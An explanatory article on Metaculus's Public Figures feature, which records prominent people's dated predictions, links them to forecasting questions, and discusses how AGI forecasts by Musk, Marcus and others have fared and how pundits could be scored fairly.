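# Metaculus Public Figures: a record of prominent people's predictions

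## What is the Public Figures feature, and how does it work?

Public Figures, or Public Figure Predictions, is an experimental feature that began in late 2021 on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It collects predictions that politicians, executives, journalists and other prominent people have made in the news, each with a quotation, a date and a source. Users link each prediction to forecasting questions on the same subject, so that readers can see what the person said, what the Metaculus crowd expected and, in time, what happened. Some of the people included run AI laboratories or comment on AI, but the feature is not specific to AI, and Metaculus explained it with examples from politics and spaceflight.

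### Questions, resolutions and the community prediction

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, which went online in 2016. The site is organized around questions, usually of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" or "When will X occur?". Metaculus' *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, since people could disagree about whether it had happened. A better question would be about the country's score in a named report for a named year.

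Each question has resolution criteria, which define in advance what will count as each outcome. The FAQ compares them to a legal contract. Only the site's administrators can rule on the outcome, which is called resolving the question. They follow the criteria and normally disregard the background notes published with the question. A yes-or-no question usually resolves Yes or No. If nobody can establish what happened, it resolves Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, the administrators annul the question.

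While a question is open, anyone with an account can enter a probability and revise it. Metaculus combines the entries into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five users with equally recent forecasts put the chance of an event at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 95 percent, the median is 30 percent. It would still be 30 percent if the highest forecast were 45. On questions about when something will happen, users spread their probability over a range of dates, and the community prediction has a median date. The main difference from a prediction market is that users don't stake money.

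### What Metaculus wanted from it

An early notice, Metaculus' *[Updated] Public Figure Predictions*, invites readers to judge for themselves how accurate public figures are "in their predictions and promises." Metaculus hoped the tool would become a "public accountability resource" and build a "transparent and legible record" of how well a person's statements about the future match what happens. The tool responds to an old complaint on the site. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, a general statement of the company's method, objects that pundits make overconfident claims, win attention for them and rarely answer for them.

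On the feature's index page, Metaculus also thanks public figures who make "clear, public, testable claims", which it says make public conversation more useful. A prediction must be specific to get an entry, for example by naming a year, because no question could settle a claim that something "could well happen before long". Someone with a page full of misses was therefore at least willing to be checked. The thanks matter because mocking people for their misses, without crediting them for being specific, would teach them to be vague.

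Metaculus supplies the quotation, the forecasts and the outcome, and leaves readers to judge the public figures. Neither notice describes a grade or ranking. It is harder to say whether anyone could turn this material into a fair score.

"Predictions and promises" is also a broad category. Biden's plan to run again was a statement of intention about something largely under his control, while Musk's moon flight depended on engineering, regulators and a customer. A politician who keeps a promise has shown something other than foresight, but the feature records both kinds of statement together.

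### How users build an entry

Each tracked person has a figure page. A user who notices a testable claim by that person can report it there by clicking "Report Prediction", filling in the details and submitting them. The resulting entry quotes the news report and links to it. Metaculus says the quotation should pick out the most important elements of the prediction, so somebody has to trim it. Trimming can remove an "if" or a "probably", but readers can follow the link to check the source.

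At this stage the entry only records the prediction. To make it comparable with anything else, a user clicks "Link Existing Question" and attaches a question already on Metaculus. An entry can have any number of linked questions. If no suitable question exists, the user can click "Create a Linked Forecast" and write one.

A user who proposes a new question has to wait for moderators to review it. According to the November 2026 version of the FAQ, moderators choose the best submissions and edit them with what Metaculus calls "a free hand". They give priority to science, technology, effective altruism, artificial intelligence, health and geopolitics. If the same priorities held when the feature was new, a claim about AI was more likely to get a question written for it than a claim about local house prices. Once forecasting has begun, staff avoid changing a question's terms unless they must,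 so the wording usually stays the same even if the person who made the claim later restates it, softens it or moves the date.

This procedure doesn't require the public figure's consent or even knowledge, because Metaculus used what people had already said in public. The political scientist Philip Tetlock had earlier proposed Alpha Pundit, a scheme in which commentators would take part willingly.

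### Direct links and context links

Metaculus distinguishes two kinds of link between questions and claims. The ideal is a direct link, to a question that resolves on exactly the terms of the claim, so its resolution also determines whether the claim was right. Once an entry has a direct link, users can add context links to questions that are informative about the claim but don't match its terms.

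Musk's claim about Starship, SpaceX's deep-space rocket, is the easiest kind to link to a question. As Metaculus put it, Starship would ferry passengers around the moon in 2023. The claim names a vehicle, an event and a year, and the event would be obvious if it occurred. A question linked directly to the claim would need to ask little more than whether Starship would carry people around the moon before 2024, which by the site's conventions means before 00:00 UTC on January 1, 2024.

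The answer is no. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa had booked such a flight under the name dearMoon and, according to SpaceNews, meant to take eight artists along. The project cancelled the flight on June 1, 2024. dearMoon's *Notice of Project Cancellation* (2024) explains that the organisers had been working with SpaceX towards a launch by the end of 2023, that this "became unfeasible", and that they had no clear schedule for the near future.

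A context link can still be useful when a prediction was clearly wrong. Metaculus' *When will SpaceX launch humans around the Moon?* (2021) opened in April 2021. In February 2025, its community prediction had a median of September 2028, with the middle half of the probability between January 2027 and January 2031. Placed beside Musk's entry, it would show readers that 96 forecasters thought the claim was wrong by about five years, rather than by a month. It would be a poor direct link, though, because its answer is a date, while the claim needs a yes or no, and its title doesn't specify the rocket.

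Biden's case looks just as easy, and Metaculus presented it that way. Biden had said he planned to run for re-election. In its early notice, Metaculus pointed to a question directly about whether he would, and gave "Will Joe Biden be the Democratic nominee in 2024?" as an example of a context link.

The question that most directly matches Biden's claim is almost certainly Metaculus' *By November 15, 2023, will President Biden officially declare his campaign* (2021), which opened in February 2021 at a web address that reads "will Joe Biden run for reelection". Biden announced his campaign in a three-minute video in April 2023 (WHYY, *President Biden officially declares he's running for reelection*), and the question resolved Yes. The resolved page shows a community prediction of 95% from 331 forecasters. On this evidence, Biden's claim was correct, and forecasters had expected it to be.

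Then, on July 21, 2024, Biden gave up the nomination, a few weeks after a poor debate performance (Jacobson and Sherman, 2024, *Joe Biden drops out, endorses Kamala Harris*). The nominee question is now one row among sixteen candidates in Metaculus' *Who will be the Democratic nominee for the 2024 US Presidential Election?*, which resolved on August 21, 2024, as "yes" for Kamala Harris and "no" for Biden.

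So the same sentence from the same politician can appear beside a Yes or a No, depending on which question a user attached. Another Metaculus question, *Before August 22, 2024, will President Joe Biden take any of these*, would add to the confusion. It asks about specific actions to end the candidacy and also resolved Yes, but here Yes counts against the spirit of the claim. If all three questions were attached to an entry, a reader skimming it who took Yes to mean "right" and No to mean "wrong" would count two marks in Biden's favour and one against, mistakenly treating the third question as support for his claim.

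Metaculus's view is that the direct link should decide and the rest is background. This is a sensible rule, but the direct question still had to add details to Biden's claim. Biden spoke of running, while the question required an official declaration and set a deadline of November 15, 2023. Had he declared that December, the question would have resolved No even though his claim came true. "Run for re-election" can also mean either entering the race, which Biden did, or standing in November, which he did not. The question's writer had to choose between these meanings more than three years before anyone could know that the choice would matter, and chose the one that turned out to be more favorable to Biden.

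According to Metaculus, the ideal linked question uses "exactly the criteria established by" the prediction, but few remarks to a reporter establish any. Musk's came close because it named a year and a rocket. For most claims, someone has to interpret the claim to link a question to it directly, and that interpretation settles much of the judgment before any forecaster or administrator is involved.

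Links also need upkeep. According to the FAQ, when Metaculus merges separate questions into a group, a single group page replaces the original pages and the comments move there. This probably happened to the original question on Biden's nomination. A reader who follows an old link to that question may land on a list of sixteen names and have to find the right row.

### From the launch to the rewrite

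Before Public Figures, Metaculus tracked the predictions of one person, Elon Musk. Futurism's *This Site Keeps Track of Elon Musk's Predictions About The Future*, apparently from late 2018, describes an interactive timeline that set Musk's forecasts beside the Metaculus community's. Musk expected a million colonists on Mars by 2120, while Metaculus users gave a 43 percent chance to any human presence off the Earth by 2100. Musk had also said in mid-2017 that people would be able to sleep in self-driving cars by the end of 2019. Public Figures extended the idea to anyone prominent enough to be quoted and let users collect the predictions.

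A forecasting newsletter covering November 2021 reported the new feature, which had a small number of figures on it. On 31 December 2021, a Metaculus account named christian promoted it in a New Year notice, *2022 Resolutions* (christian, 2021).

Under the early rules, a user proposing a new figure had to post a comment with a direct quotation, the name of the news source, a link to it, the date of the prediction and at least one related Metaculus question. Metaculus would create the page only after accepting three such submissions for that person.

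Metaculus later relaxed the rule so that users could suggest a public figure with just a name. *Public Figures* (christian, 2022) sets out the easier rule. It is dated May 26, 2022, and was last edited on October 12, 2023, so the change came no later than the second date. Suggestions still had a better chance of being accepted quickly if they included a quotation, a link, a date, a related question and a reason for tracking the person. christian also asked to be tagged in the comment. Metaculus gave no reason for relaxing the rule. Perhaps too few users were willing to gather three sourced claims for a stranger's page, and staff had taken on more of the work.

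In October 2024 Metaculus replaced the software for its entire site. Sylvain (2024) announced the change on October 7 in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*, and Metaculus told outside programmers that the new code would be easier to build on. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a post on another forum, the same staff member, Chevalier, called the new site nearly complete, "with some less-used features cut or simplified". The post does not list those features, so it does not show whether Public Figures was one of them.

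Public Figures looks like one of the simplified features. After the rewrite, its pages appear as question series, Metaculus's term for sets of questions on one theme without prize money. Metaculus' *Elon Musk* has 31 questions, a prize pool of $0, and start and end dates of January 1, 1970. Metaculus' *Sigal Samuel*, on a reporter at Vox, has 12 questions and the same two dates. Many computer systems count time from that day, and software often displays it when a date field is empty. Someone, or a script, seems to have moved the figure pages into a template made for tournaments. Metaculus' *Matthew Yglesias*, on the American blogger and journalist, repeats the same introduction with a different name in it.

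That introduction still says that "important public predictions" are displayed with linked questions alongside them, which doesn't seem to fit the new format. The FAQ describes a question series as questions and a leaderboard, and doesn't mention a place for a dated quotation with its source. Without the quotation, a page for a figure such as Elon Musk is only a list of questions considered relevant to him.

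### Where it stands in 2026

Metaculus does not appear to have announced either a closure or a revival. Its review of mid-2024 to February 2025 has an item headed "Holding Public Figures Accountable", but the item describes forecasts that Metaculus supplied to Verity, a news site founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, rather than the Public Figures feature (Metaculus, 2025). Metaculus' *Verity* gathers 129 questions that appear beside Verity's stories and in its newsletter and podcast. Their purpose is similar to that of Public Figures, since readers can compare a confident claim in the news with the crowd's estimate. But the questions follow the day's stories and don't build a record of any one person.

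The Metaculus menu had no Public Figures entry in June or October 2026. In June it offered indexes, leaderboards, a hub on labour, the US midterms and the war in Iran, among other things. In July Metaculus counted 41 question series. Those at the top of the list covered subjects such as quantum computing, disease prevention and Taiwan, and none of them was about an individual person.

This is weak evidence that the feature had closed, since pages can stay online for years after a site stops linking to them from its front page. It is better evidence that Metaculus had stopped promoting the feature. The company's 2026 essay *Less Noise, More Truth* still complained about pundits who never answer for their claims, but it argued for the community prediction without mentioning that Metaculus had once built a tool for recording pundits' predictions.

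## Which AI predictions does it cover, and how have they fared?

At least six people who build AI or are well known for their views on it have figure pages on Metaculus. Elon Musk's is by far the largest, with 31 questions in October 2024, though he also makes predictions about cars, rockets and Mars. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur who has long been skeptical of mainstream AI, has six questions. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, has two, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also have pages. So do a few writers who cover AI among other subjects, including Tom Chivers, a science journalist who wrote a book about AI risk and has 11 questions, and Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist.

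These are counts of questions, not of predictions, so Musk's 31 could come from far fewer than 31 claims.

Metaculus Public Figures doesn't seem to have pages for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun or Ray Kurzweil. Amodei is the oddest omission, because people wanted to check his 2025 claim that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, judged the claim false, and readers argued over the verdict in the comments.

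The Metaculus account christian posted entries for four of the six: *A public prediction by Carl Shulman* on February 15, 2022, *A public prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky* on April 18, 2022, *A public prediction by Gary Marcus* on June 8, 2022, and *A public prediction by Sam Altman* on June 21, 2023. Copies saved since the 2024 rewrite show the title and date but no quotation. The claims below are therefore predictions that people with figure pages made publicly, but they may not be the ones the entries quoted. Only Marcus's can be matched to an entry with much confidence, because his entry went up eight days after he challenged Musk to a bet, and the bet produced six Metaculus questions, the same number as on his page.

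### Musk's 2029 date and Marcus's five tasks

At the end of May 2022, Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that 2029 felt like a pivotal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence. "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then," Musk wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022).

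Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against Musk's AGI prediction. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus published the terms in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). To count as AGI, AI would have to manage at least three of five tasks that Marcus had drawn up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk had not replied when the article came out.

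Matthew Barnett, a Metaculus user, turned the tasks into questions with a deadline of the end of 2029, and added another on whether AI would complete more than two of the tasks. The table gives the latest community prediction found for each question.

| Marcus's task | Community prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, conflicts and motives | 99% | December 2024 |
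| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, beyond the literal text | 99% | December 2024 |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | 90% | October 2024 |
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | 90% | December 2024 |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | 26% | 2025 |
| At least three of the five | 96% | December 2024 |

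Metaculus forecasters favored Musk's side from the start. In June 2022 Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reported that they thought Musk would probably win, and remarked that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to profit by taking the bet in his place. Forecasters later became more confident that AI would manage some of the tasks. The community prediction for the proofs task was 83 percent in October 2024, according to a copy of Barnett's *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* that lists the related questions, and it reached 90 percent by December.

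Two years on, the forecasts for the first two tasks look right. Current models can read a whole novel and discuss why the characters behave as they do. Alexander pointed out in 2022 that the fair test is a new novel, since a model may have read thousands of essays about *Les Misérables*. There is still a little room to argue about how many mistakes "reliably" allows.

AI has progressed fastest on proofs. In 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked versions of research-level proofs, including proofs that AI had found itself. The remaining difficulty is that the task covers "arbitrary" proofs, so even if AI does it routinely, someone could still find a proof it fails on. A typical paper relies on theorems from other papers, and if nobody has put those into a computer-checkable library, the AI has to translate them as well.

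For the prediction about code, the remaining obstacle is the requirement that the program be bug-free, since AI agents now write programs many times longer than 10,000 lines. Testing can find bugs in a long program but can't ordinarily show that none are left. Manifold, a prediction market that mainly uses play money, has a question titled *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. The person who wrote it called the original condition "untestable" and replaced it with a looser one. Traders there gave the looser version an 80 percent chance, lower than Metaculus forecasters gave the strict one.

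Of Marcus's remaining predictions, the one that AI will not be able to work as a competent cook has the best chance of proving right. Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* had 302 forecasters in 2025 and a median of 26 percent. The terms, which Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces, require a public demonstration in at least three kitchens that the robot did not see in training. It must prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients, and take no more than 130 percent of a professional's time. It gets up to a week to learn where things are. It may fail no more than 1 percent of the time, a standard that many competent cooks would not meet. One ruined dish in twenty is a failure rate of 5 percent, so the robot must either cook all twenty without a failure or make at least a hundred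 to be allowed one. But working in three kitchens is easier than meeting Marcus's standard of "any old random kitchen".

As of late 2026, there is a good case that AI can already do three of the five tasks (films, novels and proofs), three years before the deadline, and a decent case that it can do a fourth. Musk never took the bet, but he would probably win it. Marcus's original essay was bolder than the bet because it predicted that AI would fail at every one of the tasks in 2029. Someone scoring each prediction separately might judge him right only about the cook.

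Even the deadline needed interpretation. Marcus wrote "In 2029", and Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* notes that this could mean the start or the end of the year. Barnett chose the end. Musk's "by then" is ambiguous in the same way, and at the present pace of AI an extra year makes a big difference.

### The same claim under different definitions of AGI

Musk did not define AGI, so Marcus's list is only one way to test the claim. Metaculus also has two broad questions about AGI, each requiring a single system to pass four tests. For "weakly general" AI, the tests are a text conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For "general" AI, the conversation lasts two hours and can include images and sound, and the system must also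 answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

In July and October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the probability falling between September 2026 and November 1, 2029. The median for general AI was November 8, 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. These ranges give a rough idea of how likely it is that Musk's date is right under each definition.

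| Definition of AGI | Chance of reaching it before 2030 | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Three of Marcus's five tasks | 96% | December 2024 |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | a little over 75% | July–October 2026 |
| Metaculus's general AI | between 25% and 50% | July–October 2026 |

Musk said he would be surprised to be wrong, which suggests he put the probability well above half. Forecasters agree with him on the first two definitions but disagree on the third, the general-AI question, probably largely because it requires a robot to build a model car. Marcus's list has one physical task, but an AI can meet his standard without doing it.

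The forecasters have also moved much closer to Musk's prediction. In October 2022, five months after his tweet, their median date for general AI was 2040. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, put it at 2033 in February 2026, and within months it had moved more than two years earlier. Compared with the community prediction, Musk's entry looked about eleven years too optimistic in 2022, but the gap is now about a year.

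### Musk's 2024 guess

Musk later moved his 2029 date forward by about four years. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning around the end of 2025.

Marcus offered to bet against it in an open letter published the next day, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The investor Damion Hankejh had proposed raising the stake to $10 million.

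The interview would have been awkward to turn into a Metaculus entry because reporters came away with different claims, and a user would have had to choose between them. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter* used a Reuters quotation in which Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years", which gave him until April 2026. Reports of his longer-range prediction differed even more. According to the transcript in Marcus's letter, Musk said the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. Fortune paraphrased this as AI being smarter than every human on earth. The transcript's claim is about a quantity, though Marcus reasonably asked what sentient compute was, while Fortune's is about ability.

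No Metaculus question seems to match the 2025 claim directly. The closest is the question on general AI, which is useful only as context. In February 2026 its forecasters still expected general AI to be years away, so by that question's standard, the predicted event had not happened by the deadline.

The guess was also wrong on ordinary readings of "smarter than any one human". The phrase has to mean more than winning at selected tasks, or chess programs would have qualified decades ago. At the end of 2025, AI was better than any person at some things and worse than most people at others. Marcus was right about Musk's original date, which Gizmodo noted late that year Musk had moved to 2026. A year later, the idea is much less far-fetched, at least in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that had defeated every mathematician who tried them.

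### Marcus's bet with Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus finally agreed on terms for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

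The list keeps the films, novels, code and proofs from 2022. It drops the cook, because neither wanted the bet to depend on progress in robotics. The new tasks are to:

- write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
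- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries

AI must do the last three tasks with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage say those three and the proofs are at the limit of what the most skilled people can do. Brundage needs AI to manage at least two of these four, even if it manages all the others.

They also fixed a weakness in the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now covers only proofs that rely on results already in computer-checkable libraries, or close enough to reach with a little extra reading. AI must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different fields. A panel that both sides accept will judge the bet, with wide discretion and time to investigate. It can count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

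At these odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to think AI had at least a 91 percent chance of succeeding (20,000 divided by 22,000) to take Brundage's side. The actual stakes are lower because both men promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The post also warns readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, which reflect Brundage's.

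In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning and Brundage 17 percent. This is the latest forecast found, and it is too old to rely on. The discovery task in particular has changed, since the judges may now have to decide whether solving a famous mathematical problem counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, and how much human involvement is "little".

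That same winter, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage three of Marcus's original five tasks by the end of 2029. Marcus had presented those three as enough for AGI. He has since changed his tests, as Musk has changed his dates, and he and Brundage agreed that managing eight of the ten new tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Forecasters thus expected Marcus to lose under the first standard but win under the second, which asks for far more and has a deadline two years earlier.

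Marcus did well over a shorter period. He predicted that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in 2025, and the LessWrong review judged him correct. Some of his newer predictions are harder to check. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* includes the claims that language models will still make "stupid errors" and that specialized models will still beat general chatbots in "many domains". Few people would bet against the first claim, since a single error could satisfy it. His prediction that driverless taxis will serve fewer than half of the world's cities with over 100,000 people is much easier to check, because someone could count the cities.

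### Altman, Shulman and Yudkowsky

Altman's clearest recent date is 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reported it in June 2026 and added that rival AI billionaires expected it sooner. The nearest Metaculus question is again the one on general AI, whose median is November 8, 2030. Judged by that question, forecasters give Altman slightly better than even odds if "by 2030" includes the whole year, but think he will more likely miss if it means before the year begins. Surpassing human intelligence is surely harder than assembling a model car and passing the question's three other tests, so they would presumably give his actual prediction lower odds.

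Another Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, resolved No. This would be useful context on Altman's page, but the question was about what his company would announce, so it could have resolved No even if he was right about the pace of AI.

A claim by Shulman about growth can be tested only after someone decides what to measure. AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous website that uses AI to help write its verdicts, attributes to him the view that a doubling every six months is likely to continue through the transition to AGI. The site considers this a good match for the cost of training the most advanced models, which it says doubles every five to eight months. It also reports that the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 84 percent from 2024 to 2025, a doubling time of nearly 14 months. The website is a weak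 source, but the claim does come out right or badly wrong depending on which of the two figures a question's author picks.

The best test of Yudkowsky's predictions was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance more gradually, publicly compared their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 percent, and Christiano put it below 8 percent. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores. Yudkowsky's estimate was closer, but he had not said that it would happen, so an entry that recorded only yes or no might have marked both of them wrong.

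## Can the record show who forecasts well?

Nuño Sempere, whose forecasting newsletter reported the feature's launch, expected it to show over time which public figures were more accurate. Sempere reasoned that Metaculus, with so many questions, would often have one on whatever a public figure had just predicted. Sempere called the feature a more adversarial version of Alpha Pundit, Philip Tetlock's scheme for willing experts.

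In *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, Tetlock (2015) proposed a match between well-known commentators and "superforecasters", the amateurs who had won forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Pundits could give their own probabilities. If they declined, a politically balanced panel of readers would estimate the probabilities their words implied, publish the estimates and invite corrections, so that pundits who refused to cooperate could still be scored.

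The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, for example, wrote that the risks "tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets." The panel thought this could mean anything from 70 to 99 percent and settled on 85. The superforecasters said 72. Other phrases were even vaguer, such as "distinct possibility," which could mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded Alpha Pundit and a second Tetlock project while both were in early planning. Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* (2016) lists the grant as $500,000. The grant does not seem to have led to a published ranking of pundits.

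Public Figures adopted the idea of tracking people without their help, but not the panel. A typical entry contains a quotation rather than a number like those Tetlock collected.

### Why a score needs a probability

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

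Suppose a public figure says that ten things "will happen", and seven do. If "will" is taken literally, as 100 percent, the mean Brier score is 0.30. If it means 90 percent, the score is 0.25, no better than answering 50 percent throughout. If it means 70 percent, the score is 0.21. A crowd that gave each event 80 percent would score 0.22, so it would beat the public figure on the first two readings and lose on the third.

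The Summers example has the same problem. The panel considered it possible to read his forecast as either 85 or 70 percent. If inflation had come in below target, he would have beaten the superforecasters at 85 percent (a score of 0.02 against their 0.08) and lost to them at 70 percent (0.09). Tetlock's method at least fixes the reading before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who already knew that seven of the ten events had happened could pick 70 percent, the reading that gives the forecaster the best score.

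Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, also requires numbers. About seven in ten of a well-calibrated forecaster's 70 percent predictions come true. Calibration is more a measure of honesty about uncertainty than of knowledge, since anyone can be well calibrated about coin tosses by always saying 50 percent.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday Mantic Matt Y* suggests treating each of a pundit's claims as a bet and asking how the whole portfolio would have done, which partly gets around the missing numbers. In the invented example, a share in each event would cost 80 cents at the crowd's odds and pay a dollar if the event happened. Ten shares would cost $8 and pay $7, so the public figure would lose a dollar. Nobody has to decide what "will" means, but the method assumes that the public figure thought each event likelier than the crowd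 did. Someone who says "will" and means 70 percent would not have bought at 80 cents.

### Which claims get in, and what to compare them with

Users choose which claims to report, so fans could fill a figure's page with hits, or critics could fill it with misses. Cold Takes' *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions*, a list by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, shows how much a few famous hits can mislead. The cartoonist Scott Adams won attention for confidently predicting Donald Trump's victory in 2016. He also gave Joe Biden no chance of winning the Democratic nomination, and then in June 2020 put Trump's chance of winning again at 100 percent "unless something big changes".

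The best remedy is to pick the source before looking at the results, for example by taking every testable claim in a year of someone's columns, but that is a lot of work for volunteers. Even organizations that score themselves don't always manage a fair sample. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* warns that the scored forecasts may not represent the rest, and that the person who made a forecast usually also scored it.

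Even if claims are chosen fairly, some people will have made easier claims than others. Anyone can get an excellent score by predicting each morning that the sun will rise. The Metaculus design has an advantage here because it compares each public figure with the crowd on the same question, and the crowd will also do well if the claim is easy.

A gap between someone's stated probabilities and how often their predictions come true means little when there are only a few claims. Someone whose 80 percent predictions come true 80 percent of the time in the long run will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, even if the ten events are unrelated. Events are often related, so one mistaken belief about inflation can make several predictions wrong. Hassabis's page has only one question. Only more claims and more years can fix this, and until then it would be better not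 to rank anyone.

Claims about AI can take a very long time to resolve. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a set of dated predictions in 2018 and promised to review them every January for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) marks predictions as correct, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Some can fail early, because a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2021 is wrong if it happens in 2020. Musk's claim about AGI by 2029 can come true early but can't fail until the deadline. In the meantime, it can be judged against Metaculus forecasts, but the crowd making those forecasts is also competing with Musk as a forecaster.

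A linked question may also fail to match the claim, as Biden's entry showed. Direct links and an outside judge both help. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*, a report on a forecasting contest's results, found that the blogger Matthew Yglesias had marked a prediction about Nancy Pelosi's retirement as correct. Pelosi had announced only that she would step down as Democratic leader, so the answer was no under the contest's wording.

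Timing also complicates comparisons with the crowd. In late December 2020 Yglesias gave probabilities for 25 events, and the following February Metaculus, with his permission, opened questions on some of them. The crowd had two more months of news and could see his numbers. Astral Codex Ten lists both forecasts for 11 events, and *Predictions are hard*, from Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, gives the outcomes. On those 11, his mean Brier score works out at 0.21 and the crowd's at 0.17. Most of the difference comes from one question, whether Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish diplomatic relations. Yglesias said 70 percent, the crowd said 38, and it didn't happen. Without that question, the two scores are almost the same (0.18 and 0.17).

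If a question is already open when someone makes a claim, users can easily compare the claim with the community prediction from that day. Otherwise they can try to open a question quickly, though on Metaculus they have to wait for a moderator. Planning ahead works better. For Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, users entered forecasts on questions from Vox journalists before Vox published its own forecasts on January 1.

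### Figures who publish their odds

Yglesias and Vox's Sigal Samuel both have figure pages, and both attach probabilities to their yearly predictions. In a December 2021 comment preserved on the archive page *Vox Future Perfect*, Scott Alexander wrote that many of the feature's public figures were journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox. He thought they were the only famous people who consistently gave clear probabilities.

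Alexander does so too. The table compares how often his and Yglesias's predictions came true at each level of confidence. Yglesias's results come from *A look back at my predictions for 2022* (Yglesias, 2022), and Alexander's come from Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*.

| Stated confidence | Yglesias, 2021 | Yglesias, 2022 | Alexander, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 29% | 70% | 71% |
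| 80% | 67% | 83% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 84% |

(Yglesias's 2022 post lists 60 percent twice, and the first is presumably a slip for 70.)

Both men were overconfident, but some of these percentages are based on very few predictions. Yglesias made only two predictions at 90 percent in 2021, and one was wrong. His mean Brier score for all 25 predictions that year was about 0.25, so he would have done about as well by assigning 50 percent to each.

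He has improved a bit since. In *What I got wrong in 2025*, Yglesias (2026) reports 50 predictions, all made at 80 percent confidence, of which 34 or 35 came true, depending on who was judging. His mean Brier score was 0.22 or 0.23, where perfect calibration would have given 0.16. Most of the shortfall came from foreign elections, where he got four out of ten right. On everything else he was right at least 75 percent of the time, close to the 80 percent he claimed.

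Samuel's record is much smaller. *Our New Year's predictions and how they fared in 2022* (Walsh, 2022) covers six of Samuel's predictions. Three were right: that China would keep its borders closed to tourists for the first half of the year, that another US state would loosen its laws on psychedelics, and that AI would find a drug worth testing in people. Two were wrong. Samuel gave a 65 percent chance that a fifth of the youngest American children would get a Covid vaccine, but far fewer did. Samuel also expected the World Health Organization to name a new variant of concern.

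The sixth prediction was that the Biden administration would value the damage from a ton of carbon emissions at $100 or more. Vox marked it partially right because one agency had proposed $190, but the contest organizers, who had borrowed the question, counted it as false. Samuel therefore got three or three and a half predictions right, which can't show whether a forecaster is good or lucky.

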